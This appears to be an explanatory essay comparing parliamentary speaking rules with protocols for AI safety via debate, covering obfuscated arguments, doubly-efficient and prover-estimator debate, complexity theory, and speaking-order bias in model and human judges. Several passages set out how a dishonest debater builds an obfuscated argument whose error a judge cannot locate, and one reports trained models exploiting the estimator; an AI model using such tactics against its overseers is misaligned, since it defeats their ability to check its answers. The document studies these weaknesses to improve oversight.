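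An assembly has some protection here that a two-sided debate lacks. Ten opponents who each checked five different steps would cover the whole argument, and one of them might know the subject. Robert's Rules help bring in new critics by giving priority to members who have not spoken. A debate with only one opponent loses that benefit, and turning the per-member cap into a per-side cap does not replace it.

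### Obfuscated arguments

In the 50-step example, the first debater might know where the error is and be hiding it. Barnes and Christiano found a worse case when they ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", one whose error neither side could locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is too long to search at random for the few wrong steps that make it fail. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

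A mathematical example shows how a debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error. Multiplying two very large primes gives a number that is not prime. A quick test can confirm this without revealing the two factors, and nobody knows a quick way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and splits the argument into two claims, that it has no factors below some value X and that it has none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the factors. If the opponent keeps subdividing the range, tracing the error to the end requires finding a factor.

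Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would work on a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments worried them more because they looked like ordinary reasoning. In the strategy they describe, a dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, argues that the answer follows from it, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has either arrived at something true or collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

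Distrusting every long argument would mean rejecting some good ones. One of the honest physics arguments had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. A dishonest debater can make the same objection to such an argument that an honest debater makes to an obfuscated one, that it contains an error somewhere but it is impossible to say where.

Barnes and Christiano showed that skilled people could build obfuscated arguments for the questions they studied, but did not measure how often trained models would do so. Barnes later wrote that the recipe for building them might not work for every claim, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still includes a solution to obfuscated arguments among the conditions for debate to work as an alignment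 method.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can rely only on arguments in which a random search would find an error if the argument failed. Either the argument is short, or it is robust, meaning that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. For example, if a 50-step argument fails only when at least 20 steps are wrong, checking five steps at random will find an error in a failed argument at least 93% of the time, compared with 10% if it failed because of a single wrong step.

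### Letting the opponent read everything first

Doubly-efficient debate deals with the problem by making one debater write out the whole argument. The original theory of debate let an honest debater use unlimited computing power, so it could find any error, however well hidden. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which an honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, while using not much more computation than it would need to do the task alone. The number of human judgments also stays the same however long the argument is.

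The basic idea is that one debater writes out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other reads them all and points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks that step. In the 50-step example, the opponent would check all 50 steps before replying and then need only one short turn, so the limit on speaking would no longer limit the search for errors.

For a problem that takes T steps of computation and S units of memory to solve, the paper's first theorem limits the debaters' work to a constant multiple of T log T and the judge's to a constant multiple of S log T. The paper's practical example is a model that drafts legal contracts, in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would have to check only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

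In return, the first debater must be able to write out the complete argument. This defeats the trick with prime numbers, because a dishonest debater would have to show that every possible factor fails, and for a large enough number nobody could finish. But it also excludes true conclusions whose full justification is too long to write, and Barnes and Christiano think there are many of these. An expert may be right to be 90% confident based on long experience, and may be unable to spell out the reasons in steps a layperson can check.

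The protocol also needs very unequal speaking limits. The first debater needs room for the entire argument, while the second needs only enough to identify one step. Equal limits would either cut off the first debater's argument or give the second more room than it needs.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

Prover-estimator debate keeps the argument short by no longer requiring the opponent to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs:

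1. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover divides that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover scores points when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and it scores more when the error is larger. The estimator loses the same number of points.

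Suppose again that one step in 50 is wrong and neither debater knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each step has a 98% chance of being right, which rejects the conclusion without locating the error. The prover picks a step and bets that 98% is too low, and in this simplified version the judge checks the step immediately. The prover gains 0.02 in the 49 cases out of 50 where the step is right and loses 0.98 in the one case where it is wrong. These cancel out, so on average the prover gains nothing by hiding an error that neither debater can find.

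The full protocol could not handle 50 subclaims at once. The estimator has to assign a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, and the proof's bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims. The prover would have to divide the argument into a few parts at a time. Dividing it into four parts, then dividing each part into four twice more, would give 64 steps.

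An estimator can use the same method against an honest prover. Even if all 50 steps are right, it can give each a 2% chance of being wrong and conclude that the argument probably fails. Each of these probabilities is off by only 0.02, so the prover has little to gain by challenging any of them. The guarantee for honest provers rules this out by requiring the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

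If a conclusion needs all four of its subclaims, ρ is 4. If it still holds when any one of them fails, at least two have to fail together to overturn it, and ρ is 2. For a conclusion that needs all 50 steps, ρ is 50, so a 2% doubt about each step can be enough to overturn it. A conclusion based on a large body of evidence can be much more stable. The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds did. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

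Stability also determines how much training the method needs. If an opponent picks subclaims at random, with q subclaims at each of d levels, catching one hidden error takes about qᵈ debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that in prover-estimator debate, roughly ρᵈ debates are enough for a useful training signal. With four subclaims at each of five levels, random picking takes about 1,024 debates. If ρ is 2, prover-estimator debate takes about 32, leaving aside constant factors. If every subclaim is essential, ρ is 4 and the advantage disappears.

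The definition of stability here comes from a July 2026 revision. An earlier version used the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, which caused an error in the main theorem. The revision uses the probability of error in each subclaim on its own.

When no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the prover's case even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, since the protocol cannot distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one. But every step of a mathematical proof matters, so they suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and use the protocol for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

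Barnes raised the same limitation in a comment on the first version, posted under Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of their work, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She praised the technical work but said it did not solve the examples she had used to introduce the problem, because it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. Brown-Cohen and Irving had acknowledged that they did not know whether most questions have stable arguments. Irving added in the discussion that the two debaters need similar knowledge and ability, because a much stronger prover could know where the error was and steer the debate away from it.

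The only attempt found so far to train models with the protocol failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used reading-comprehension questions and found that the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing useful. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training teaches. The experiment is weak evidence about more capable models, because both debaters were copies of a model with only a billion parameters and, before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability.

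Equal word limits also serve no purpose in prover-estimator debate. The prover has to write the argument, while the estimator gives a set of probabilities, so a designer has to set each debater's limit according to its role.

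## Alternating turns: the rule and the theory

Once each debater has an allowance of words, someone has to decide who speaks when. In an assembly, the chair chooses among the members who want the floor. *Rules of Order* says the chair should prefer "the one opposed to the last speaker", on the grounds that alternating between "the friends and enemies of a measure" best serves the assembly's interests.

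### How a chair alternates

Alternation is only the chair's third consideration. The member who made the motion comes first, and members who have not yet spoken come before those who have. The chair alternates sides among the remaining claimants, and only after learning which side each is on. Jim Slaughter gives the same order for the current edition, with alternation "if possible".

Suppose again that 30 members favor a motion, 10 oppose it, and all of them want to speak. Alternation gives each side 10 of the first 20 speeches. The next 20 all go to supporters, because the opponents have each spoken once and must wait until everyone else has. Alternation doesn't give the sides equal time overall, but it protects the smaller side if members end the debate early. If the chair picked speakers at random, the opponents could expect only about five of the first 20 speeches.

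Alternation also helps members make up their minds. Under Reed's Rules, a manual that the Washington State Legislature publishes, the presiding officer should call on an opponent after the mover, "and so alternate the debate", to have members discuss all sides. According to the manual, the purpose of debate is to compare views so that the majority can form "a just judgment".

Some meetings turn the chair's preference into a fixed sequence. Under the California Democratic Party's *2025 October EBoard Sunday General Session Voting Procedures* (2025), members line up at microphones and speak for one minute each, alternately for and against, until the presiding officer closes the discussion. Anyone who argues against their assigned side has to stop. This is close to an AI debate with assigned sides, but the main reason to take turns in an AI debate is to let each side answer the other. The members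 at the microphones don't have to answer each other, and can deliver a prepared speech whatever the last speaker said.

### Five facts and two arguments

The economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) worked out in *Debates and Decisions* how much a reply can help a listener who has very little time. Their model has five facts, called aspects, each of which favors one of two answers. The right answer is the one that at least three aspects favor. Each aspect can favor either answer, so there are 32 possible states of the world.

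Two debaters, Alice and Bob, know all five aspects, while the listener knows none. Each debater wants a different answer to win. To make an argument, a debater reveals one aspect that favors their own answer. The listener has time for only two arguments. With three, they could ask Alice for three favorable aspects and never make a mistake.

Glazer and Rubinstein compared three formats. For each, they looked for the rule for choosing a winner that led to the fewest mistakes.

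| Format | Fewest mistakes | Accuracy if all 32 states are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives both arguments | 4 | 87.5% |
| Alice and Bob give one each, simultaneously | 5 | 84.4% |
| Alice gives one, then Bob replies with one | 3 | 90.6% |

If Alice speaks alone and the listener accepts any two favorable aspects, she wins wrongly in all ten states where exactly two aspects favor her. The listener makes fewer mistakes by numbering the aspects and accepting a pair only if both come from 1, 2 and 3 or both are 4 and 5. If at least three aspects favor Alice, two of them must be in the same group, so she never loses when she should win. She wins wrongly only in the four states where exactly two aspects favor her and both are in the same group.

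When the debaters speak simultaneously, the best rule arranges the aspects in a circle, and Bob wins if the aspect he raises is next to the one Alice raises. Suppose 1 and 2 favor Alice, while 3, 4 and 5 favor Bob, so Bob should win. He can beat 1 with 5 and 2 with 3, but he has to guess which one Alice will choose, so he wins only half the time. Ten states become guessing games like this one, so the rule makes five mistakes on average.

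When Bob can hear Alice first, the listener can use this rule:

| Alice argues | Replies that win for Bob | Replies that lose for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3, 4 or 5 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 1 or 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 2 or 5 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 1 or 3 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 |

Suppose that 2, 4 and 5 favor Alice, and 1 and 3 favor Bob, so Alice should win. If she opened with 2, Bob would win by answering with 3, and if she opened with 5, he would win by answering with 1. So she opens with 4. Bob now needs 2 or 5 to win, but both favor Alice, so she wins.

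Bob's failure shows that both 2 and 5 favor Alice. With the aspect she argued, that gives her three, a majority. Openings with 2 and 5 work the same way. But openings with 1 and 3 have only one winning reply each, so a win with either shows only that two aspects favor her. This explains two of the three mistakes, where Alice wins wrongly with only 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, in her favor. The third mistake happens when exactly 1, 3 and 5 favor her. She should win, but Bob has a winning reply to any of those openings.

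Using two weaker openings reduces the total number of errors. Alice has exactly three aspects in ten states, and an opening with two winning replies lets her win in only one of them. If all five openings were like that, she would wrongly lose in at least five states. An opening with a single winning reply lets her win in three of the ten but adds one wrong win. Two such openings and three stricter ones cover nine of the ten states, leaving two wrong wins and one wrong loss.

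The improvement comes from combining a sequence of turns with a judging rule designed for it. Changing the speaking order alone would still leave five mistakes. If the listener kept the circle rule and let Bob hear Alice before he spoke, Bob would always win when Alice has only aspects 1 and 2, but he would also win in the five states where she has three aspects that are not all side by side.

### What the model assumes

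The debaters in this model cannot lie, so it leaves out the main problem that AI debate is supposed to solve. But allowing claims that might be false can help. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a debate in which Alice lists three aspects that she says favor her, and Bob wins if he can show that one of them favors him. This debate produces no mistakes, and nobody has to prove more than one aspect. The order of turns matters because Bob has to hear the list before he can choose which aspect to attack.

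The listener must also consider the order in which arguments are made. All five aspects carry equal weight, yet under the best sequential rule, a debater who answers 1 with 3 loses, and so does one who answers 3 with 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model has some pair like this. A listener who only counted arguments would have one for each side and no way to choose between them.

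People sometimes read meaning into what a speaker leaves out. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a dispute over which of two television channels was better. The opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programs, and the students could answer with an equally good report on Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the better answer. The researchers suggest that skipping Wednesday looks like an admission that Wednesday's report favors the other side.

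People are much less likely to follow an arbitrary table of winning replies. The researchers think that real judging rules have to be easy to state in ordinary language. Suppose the five aspects are facts about five cities, two of them in the Far East, and the judge's rule can mention only whether a city is in that region. The best sequential rule then requires Bob to answer a Far Eastern city with the other one, and any other city with another from outside the region, which produces seven mistakes. Requiring a single speaker to give two cities from the same group produces only four. In the model, a judge who can apply only simple rules therefore makes fewer mistakes with one speaker than with two.

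A program could follow the table exactly. A listener free to ignore it might also have reason to follow it, because the rule is part of an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. For example, if Alice opens with 1 and Bob answers with 3, the listener can infer that 2 favors Alice, since Bob would otherwise have used it. Alice then has a majority unless both remaining aspects favor Bob, so she has a 75% chance of being right. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020), a later paper by the same economists, proves that the listener's best rule is always part of some equilibrium in a related model.

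But the original game has other equilibria. In one that Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural, Alice names the first aspect in her favor and Bob names the next one in his. The listener then makes seven mistakes. If debaters and a judge learned by playing against each other, they might settle on this equilibrium instead of the better rule.

A sequence of turns can also magnify advantages unrelated to being right. *Sequential versus simultaneous debates* (Blanchenay, 2010) describes a model by Levy and Razin in which two debaters bid for a listener's attention. One proposal takes one slot to explain, the other takes two, and only two slots are available. The simpler proposal always wins if the debaters bid for one slot at a time, but only three-quarters of the time if they bid for both at once. An AI debate with fixed turns has no bidding, so this result doesn't carry over directly,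 but it is a reason to test whether a sequence helps the correct answer or just the one that is easier to explain.

### "There is" and "for all"

In the theory of Irving and colleagues, debaters can say anything, and the judge checks the final point in the argument. Suppose Alice claims the club can hold its bake sale this weekend. She names a day, Bob names a requirement, and the judge checks whether that day meets it.

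| Day | Is the hall free? | Are there enough volunteers? |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday | No | Yes |
| Sunday | Yes | No |

Neither day works, so Alice is wrong. If she goes first, Bob can always win by naming the requirement her day fails. If Bob goes first, Alice can always win by naming the day that meets his requirement. If they choose simultaneously and play well, each wins half the time.

The order of turns determines what Alice needs to be sure of winning. If she goes first, she can be sure only if there is a day that meets all the requirements. If Bob goes first, she needs only a day for each requirement, and the days can differ. Logicians call "there is" and "for all" quantifiers and write them as ∃ and ∀. Alice's turn acts as ∃ because she needs only one move that works, and Bob's acts as ∀ because she has to be able to win whatever move he makes.

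A third turn would let Alice answer Bob's objection, perhaps by saying that the school has a free hall on Saturday. The question would then be whether there is a day for which every objection has an answer (∃∀∃). Giving Alice two turns in a row would not have this effect, because "there is a day and there is a hall" amounts to one longer move.

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues assume a polynomial-time judge, whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. They ask what this judge could decide after listening to perfect debaters.

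| Turns | What the judge can decide | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Problems it can solve alone | P |
| 1 | Whether there is a solution it can check, such as a completed sudoku | NP |
| 2 | Whether there is a move that survives every reply | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number, n | Statements with n alternating quantifiers | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question's length | Any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

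Each additional turn lets the judge decide problems one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Theorists usually assume that each level contains problems missing from the one below, but nobody has proved this. PSPACE contains the whole hierarchy and includes problems such as playing perfectly in a game like Go with a limit on the number of moves.

The underlying idea is much older than AI debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines, theoretical computers that switch between steps where at least one branch must succeed and steps where every branch must.

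Although the answer depends on every possible line of argument, the judge follows only one. With two options at each of 20 turns, a debate could go in more than a million ways, but the judge reads just 20 moves. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali. Alice says the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Nobody has to compare the beaches or the weather. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of attacking Bali, she should have lost, because Bob had already given a better answer than Alaska.

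### Following a lie to its source

Irving and colleagues show how alternation works in a long calculation by having the debaters count prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half. She correctly gives four for 1–8, so she has to claim three for 9–16, where there are only two. Bob chooses 9–16, and Alice has to divide that range as well.

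Alice says that there is one prime in 9–12, which is true, and two in 13–16, which is false. Bob chooses 13–16. Alice says that there is one prime in 13–14, which is true, and one in 15–16, which is false. Bob chooses 15–16. Alice now has to say which of the two numbers is prime, and she says 15. Bob chooses that claim, and the judge divides 15 by 3. Until then, the judge has only had to check that Alice's figures add up.

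Bob needed four choices to find the lie, and for the numbers up to a billion he would need about 30. This works only if he sees Alice's figures before each choice. If he had to choose while she was still writing them, he would be guessing which half contained the lie, and his chance of guessing right every time could be as low as one in 16 with four choices, or about one in a billion with 30. Debaters who write simultaneously could avoid guessing only by waiting a round before each reply.

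The judge may not even have to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits, or binary digits, a judge must inspect. Suppose a circuit of about a million simple logical operations could answer the question. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob identifies one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation he means and three more to check its result against its two inputs. Doubly-efficient debate divides the work in the same way.

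Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues prove that the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the length of the input for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. Changing which debater starts changes that number by at most one. In theory, strict alternation has only a small drawback, since letting a debater send longer messages, instead of making the two alternate bit by bit, could shorten the transcript by at most half.

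These figures apply to formal calculations, where a single operation makes sense by itself. A person checking one sentence of an argument may need to read several others to understand it. The researchers leave open whether debates between real language models would need as little reading.

### When the opponent cannot find the lie

In the prime example, Bob has to know how many primes are in each range. He does in the original theory, because both debaters have unlimited computing power. Li and colleagues point out that finding the false part of an argument can be much harder than dividing the argument into parts. When neither debater can find the false part, the argument is obfuscated, as described earlier, and taking turns no longer leads the judge to the lie.

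Li and colleagues designed a protocol that keeps the alternation but doesn't require Bob to know which part is false. Suppose Alice's conclusion needs the support of most published papers on a subject, and she says two-thirds support it. As in the earlier example of drug studies, she can be wrong about the majority only if she is wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counted as support. Bob chooses one of those papers at random, so if she is wrong about the majority, he has at least a 25% chance of choosing a paper she is wrong about. Alice then has to defend her claim about that paper in the same way.

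If each level of the argument is like this one, Bob has at least a one in 64 chance of following a lie through three levels. It would take up to 147 debates to have a 90% chance of catching it. With 99 papers or other supporting claims at each level, checking everything would mean looking at 970,299 claims.

At each level, Bob can also object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors. If she says that only 50 of 99 papers support her, for example, a single error could overturn her conclusion. She then loses if Bob objects, even if she is right, so she has to find a more robust argument.

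This protocol works for the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee is stronger because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for each question instead of on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer checks if it treats human judgments as a black box that it can consult but not analyze. When debaters cannot find each other's errors, alternation is still useful, but it takes many debates to do what a better-informed opponent could do in one.

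### Committing to an answer

In the digit game that Irving and colleagues tested, the liar won less often if it had to commit to a false digit before play began. Without that commitment, it won whenever the judge chose any wrong digit. The table shows how often the judge chose the right digit.

| | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels chosen at random | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate without commitment | 59.7% | 74.4% |
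| Debate with commitment | 85.2% | 88.9% |

With six pixels, debate without commitment raised accuracy by 15 percentage points, and commitment added another 14.5. With four pixels, debate alone added 11.5 points and commitment another 25.5. Commitment helped more in the four-pixel game, where the honest debater could reveal only two pixels. If the liar had committed to an 8, the honest debater could look for two pixels that fit the true digit better than an 8. Without that commitment, the same two pixels had to help rule out all nine wrong digits.

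The judge compared only two digits when the liar committed and all ten when the liar did not. The true digit still had to beat every alternative when the liar committed, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and the liar won the image if any of them succeeded. The main difference was that commitment let the honest debater know which alternative to argue against in each game.

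The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from taking turns. It had no version where the debaters chose their pixels simultaneously, so the gain over random pixels could come partly from having an honest debater choose half of them. The debater who moved second also did better, with or without commitment. The debaters were search programs, not trained models. They could consult the judge while planning and tried 10,000 continuations before each move. Debaters that had to predict the judge's reactions might play less well.

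The remaining errors were partly a result of the rules. In most successful lies, the dishonest debater claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for example by calling a 5 an 8. The debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so the honest debater couldn't show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably explains the pattern. Alternating turns are less useful if the rules keep debaters from showing the evidence that would refute a lie.

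In an assembly, the wording of the motion commits only its supporters, so one opponent may object that a bake sale would raise too little money and another that it would attract too many customers. The rules of an AI debate can hold both sides to their answers.

### Fairness and checking

Assemblies alternate between sides mainly for fairness. Alternation gives the smaller side an early share of the debate and ensures that members hear both sides before they vote. An AI debate with one debater on each side and equal allowances does both in any order, even if the debaters write simultaneously, so these reasons do not by themselves justify alternating turns before a judge.

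The stronger reason for alternating turns is that a debater who has heard a claim can choose the reply that tests it best. This doesn't require a chair to decide who speaks next. Glazer and Rubinstein considered a format in which Alice's first argument determined whether she or Bob gave the second. The minimum number of mistakes was still three, as when Bob always replied.

It does require a stricter rule about what counts as a reply. Under Reed's Rules, a member's remarks must be relevant to the question before the assembly, but they don't have to address the previous speech. In the prime game, Alice must defend the exact range that Bob chose. If she could talk about another range instead, the debaters would still alternate, but Bob could never trace her lie to the number 15.

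## Who speaks first and who speaks last

Even strict alternation doesn't settle which side starts and which side finishes. Under the 1915 edition of Robert's Rules, the member who made the motion had the first claim to speak and, according to *Art. VII. Debate*, could also close the debate. To close, the mover needed to have some of the usual 20 minutes left and had to wait until everyone else who wanted to speak had done so. A vote to end the debate also ended this privilege, but the House of Representatives had once let a member who reported a proposal from a committee make a closing speech even after such a vote.

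The current edition still lets the mover speak first but appears to have dropped the mover's right to speak last. The University of Arizona's *Opinion of the Senate Parliamentarian* (2021) quotes the edition's main rules on debate for a faculty senate. The quoted rules give the mover first claim to the floor but no special claim to the last speech. Both the mover and opponents can speak again once everyone else who wants to speak has had a turn.

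Part of the old arrangement survives in appeals against the chair's rulings. Each member may speak once and the chair twice, according to *Brainteasers Archive*, a set of quiz questions on the current edition. The chair can therefore explain the ruling and later answer objections to it.

Other members can also try for the last word. As Slaughter explains in *Brainteasers #4*, the current Robert's Rules let a member argue about a motion and finish by moving to end the debate. If the assembly agrees, nobody can answer that speech. The fourth edition of the Standard Code forbids members to do both in one speech.

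The mover probably gets a closing speech because one member might have to answer many. If ten members oppose a bake sale, they can spend 200 minutes raising objections, and the mover has 20 minutes to defend it. Keeping one speech for the end lets the mover hear every objection before replying. An AI debate has only one opponent, with the same allowance, so also giving the opener the last word would just give one side an extra turn. A proposer defending an answer against a critic may still need that turn, as Alice did in the 2026 training experiments, but only if the reply helps the judge.

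### The argument nobody answers

The usual worry about AI debate is that sequential turns unfairly favor the second speaker, because only that debater can reply within the same round. The table compares sequential with simultaneous turns over three rounds when Alice goes first.

| Format | Alice can answer | Bob can answer | Left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Bob's first two arguments | All three of Alice's arguments | Bob's last argument |
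| Simultaneous | Bob's first two arguments | Alice's first two arguments | Both last arguments |

In the sequential format, Bob gets one more reply than Alice and can save a misleading claim for the end, when she can no longer expose it. Giving Alice one more turn would only shift that opportunity to her. The imbalance is greatest in short debates. In a single round, Bob can answer everything Alice says but she can't reply to him, while over ten rounds he gets ten replies to her nine.

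### Model judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the extra reply matters. Their study is now old, but it covered nine datasets, with 128 questions from each, in subjects such as reading comprehension, mathematics and logic. In the main experiments, two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds before judges that ranged from a small open model to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Switching between simultaneous and sequential turns made no significant difference to the judges' accuracy, and the researchers concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant.

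Average accuracy can hide a bias toward one speaker, however. Kenton and colleagues randomized whether the correct answer came first or second. Suppose an unbiased judge would be right 70% of the time. A bias toward the second speaker might raise that to 80% when the correct side speaks second and lower it to 60% when it speaks first, leaving the average at 70%. The judges in the study often favored one position, more so in debates than in the other protocols.

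The comparison also tested only part of what going second involves. In both formats, Bob's argument came last in the transcript, after Alice's. The simultaneous version removed only his extra reply.

The same study found that cutting the number of turns from three to one made no significant difference in debate or consultancy. When debaters write simultaneously, a one-turn debate contains no replies, so replies seem to have added little for these judges. That could also explain why an extra reply for Bob made no difference. Kenton and colleagues found the result mildly discouraging but suggested that debaters trained for the task might make better use of later rounds.

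A year later, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found a clear advantage for the second speaker. The experiment used 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. These have no agreed right answer, so the researchers counted wins instead of correct verdicts. Four models debated one another in six pairings, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words.

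Each pairing produced 290 sequential debates. If order didn't matter, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and would win more than 162 only about 2% of the time. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance would predict. The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models with the highest and lowest win rates of the four. When one debater nearly always wins, speaking order can make little difference.

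Part of the second speaker's advantage may have come from how the models chose sides. Before each sequential debate, one model read a description of the judge and picked a position to defend. The researchers wrote the description to clash with the model's own view, and models often changed sides to suit it. But the actual judge had instructions to be objective and did not share the described outlook. If the model that chose its side also spoke first, it would often have defended the less convincing position.

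The position being argued certainly mattered. On average, the judge picked the same position in about 86% of the sequential debates on a given question, whichever models were arguing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that second speakers won more often, but weaker evidence that speaking second was the only reason.

### Human judges

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in people. They gave 369 participants one debate each about a detective story. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The participants had not read the story, so they knew only what the debaters told them.

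The debaters alternated, with three turns each. They began by describing the case without accusing anyone, then argued for their suspect's guilt, and finally rebutted each other. Participants were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

Most participants read debates in which the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit weaknesses in human judgment. But the gap was even larger among the 72 who read an unaltered debate, at 75% and 32%. In that group, 51 people (71%) chose the first speaker's suspect, compared with about 61% across the whole study.

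These figures may exaggerate the effect of speaking order, because the study used only four stories and kept the same order in every version of a story. The correct side went first in two stories and second in the other two, so any difference in difficulty between those pairs would look like an effect of order.

Accuracy varied widely between the four stories, at 72%, 66%, 51% and 29% among the 242 participants whose explanations the researchers analyzed. If the stories are split into two pairs, the pairs' average accuracies differ by 8, 14 or 29 points, depending on the split, so the stories alone could produce a gap of 22 points. The correct side happened to go first in the easiest story. Running each story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories.

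Overall, the participants picked the right suspect about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing between the two. When the arguments help a judge so little, speaking order can affect the verdict more.

### Speaking first in a group that votes

First speakers also had more influence in *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, September 2026), a study of models that discuss a question and then vote. Each group had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The three spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority's final answer became the group's answer. The study tested ten combinations of models on about 800 multiple-choice questions.

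Xu and colleagues measured influence on questions where the stronger and weaker models gave different answers when working alone and the group later adopted one of those answers. The group adopted the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The group's overall accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

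Only the first speaker gives an opening answer without having heard anyone else. The others can be drawn toward that answer, and their replies then reinforce it. When the stronger model spoke last, telling it to be less agreeable raised its influence to 68.4%, which suggests that it had been deferring to the others.

Debaters with assigned sides cannot adopt the first speaker's view, so much of this advantage should disappear in an AI debate. But an argument's position on the page can still sway the judge. Xu and colleagues contrast the first-speaker advantage they found in conversation with an earlier experiment in which models wrote their views independently and the views placed later had more influence.

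### Why the direction varies

The experiments differ in too many ways to show why one speaker or the other has the advantage. The type of judge may be one reason. Liu and colleagues' participants had to read the turns in sequence, and may have formed a theory of the crime early and fitted later evidence to it, whereas a model receives the whole transcript at once. Models also differ from one another, so Claude 3.5 Haiku's tendency to favor second speakers may not extend to a newer model.

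Whether it is better to speak first or last could also depend on the task. In a debate about a detective story, the first speaker can describe what happened before anyone disputes it. A moral dilemma comes with its facts already stated, so describing them first helps less, and the final argument may matter more.

Liu and colleagues also barred debaters from introducing new evidence in their rebuttals, the last turn of the debate, which made it harder for the second speaker to win with a surprise. They did not test debates without this rule, so its effect is unknown.

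Longer debates may weaken the effect of speaking order. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) assigned models to play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American, and had them debate in all six possible orders. Order significantly affected the attitudes they expressed on three of four topics. In the opening statements and early rounds, all three leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. After ten rounds, their closing statements were much the same whoever had started. However, the study measured the speakers' attitudes, and a judge's verdict might not follow the same pattern.

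A designer therefore has to test the particular judge and format for bias toward one speaking position. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 200 debates give an 80% chance of detecting a judge who picks the second speaker 60% of the time. If the judge does so only 55% of the time, the same chance requires about 800 debates. Every question should appear in both orders, with the correct answer second in half the debates.

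### Letting both sides write at once

Simultaneous turns give the debaters an equal number of replies. Carro and colleagues used them in their 2026 comparison of human and model judges because they had found a second-speaker advantage in their earlier study. The judge still has to read one argument first, but neither argument responds to the other within a round, so a designer can show them in either order. With sequential turns, swapping the arguments would put the second debater's reply before the claim it answers.

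An assembly could not debate this way, since members cannot follow two speeches at once. They could read statements written at the same time, but that would replace the spoken debate.

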